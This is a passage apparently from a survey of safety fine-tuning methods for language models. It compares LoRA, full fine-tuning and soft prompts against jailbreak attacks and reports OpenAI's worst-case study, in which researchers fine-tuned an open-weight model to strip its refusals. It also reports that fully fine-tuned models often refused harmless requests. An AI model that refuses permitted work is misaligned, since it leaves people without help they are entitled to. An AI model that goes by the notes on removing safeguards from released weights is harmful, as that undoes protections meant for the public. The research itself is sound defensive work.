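| Qwen2.5 7B | None added | 40.1% | 7.65 | 70.4 | 71.2 | 80.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Full fine-tuning | 0.1% | 6.64 | 67.2 | 60.4 | 79.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | LoRA | 7.8% | 7.64 | 69.5 | 70.2 | 81.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None added | 18.3% | 7.43 | 54.5 | 45.8 | 68.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Full fine-tuning | 0.1% | 6.06 | 9.3 | 32.6 | 66.3 |
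| Llama 3.1 8B | LoRA | 0.5% | 7.31 | 53.5 | 45.6 | 68.4 |

Full fine-tuning gave the strongest protection but did far more damage to other abilities. Llama's knowledge score fell well below chance. The fully fine-tuned models often refused harmless requests, which probably explains much of the drop. Adding general data to full fine-tuning limited the damage but weakened the protection. On a Mistral model, LoRA did somewhat more damage than in the table, lowering the knowledge score from 56.8 to 53.4.

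Mou and colleagues also added new types of attack to the training data in three stages, as a developer might after each round of testing. With LoRA, the success rate of attacks on Llama fell from 18.3% to 10.8%, then 5.8%, then 1.5%. The knowledge score fell by less than a point, and the chat score fell from 7.43 to 7.16.

In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) found a similar advantage in models trained to reason step by step. Rank-one modules on the MLP layers made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did, and largely preserved their scores in mathematics, science and code. Modules on only the middle third of the layers did nearly as well. The safety tests used plain harmful requests, so they don't show how the models would respond to disguised ones.

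In a simplified linear model, Xue and Mirzasoleiman proved that the loss of an old ability is at most roughly proportional to

extra rank / intrinsic dimension of the old ability

Extra rank is the amount by which the module's rank exceeds what the safety task needs. With an extra rank of 4 and an ability spread over 100 dimensions, the loss is at most about 4% of what complete forgetting would cause. An ability spread over few dimensions is much less protected. The researchers suggest that this is why LoRA lost its advantage on a chat model with 1.5 billion weights, where the ability being preserved was instruction following. But Mou and colleagues found a clear advantage for LoRA on larger chat models, so model size or training settings may matter more than the kind of ability.

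A low cost isn't guaranteed either, since the always-on module tested alongside gated ones clearly weakened school mathematics.

Soft prompts can also make a model safer. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) describes a company that finds a safety problem in a model it has released, trains a soft prompt to bring the model's behaviour closer to that of a safer model, and sends customers this small file instead of new weights. *Sysformer* (2025) uses a trained module to adapt the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation, to each request. The gap between the frozen model's refusal rates for harmful and safe requests was at least as large as with a LoRA module, and in some cases up to 50% larger. In models that already had safety training, most of the benefit came from fewer refusals of safe requests.

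A developer needs only the base model and suitable training data to use a separate safety module or soft prompt. But anyone with the weights can leave out the module or prompt, and merging a LoRA module into the weights doesn't protect it from further training.

### Testing for later fine-tuning before release

Since no repair can restrict someone who has the weights, a developer deciding whether to release a model has to consider what it could do without its refusals. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025, OpenAI ran a worst-case study. Its researchers acted as a well-resourced adversary and trained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

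The resulting model performed worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that was below the company's threshold for high risk in these areas. Compared with existing open-weight models, it added at most a little capability in biology. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

A test like this measures what a model can do once its safeguards are removed, whereas an ordinary refusal test measures only the safeguards. The result still depends on how well the developer imitates an attacker. Someone who later finds better training data or methods may be able to make the same weights more dangerous than the test suggested.
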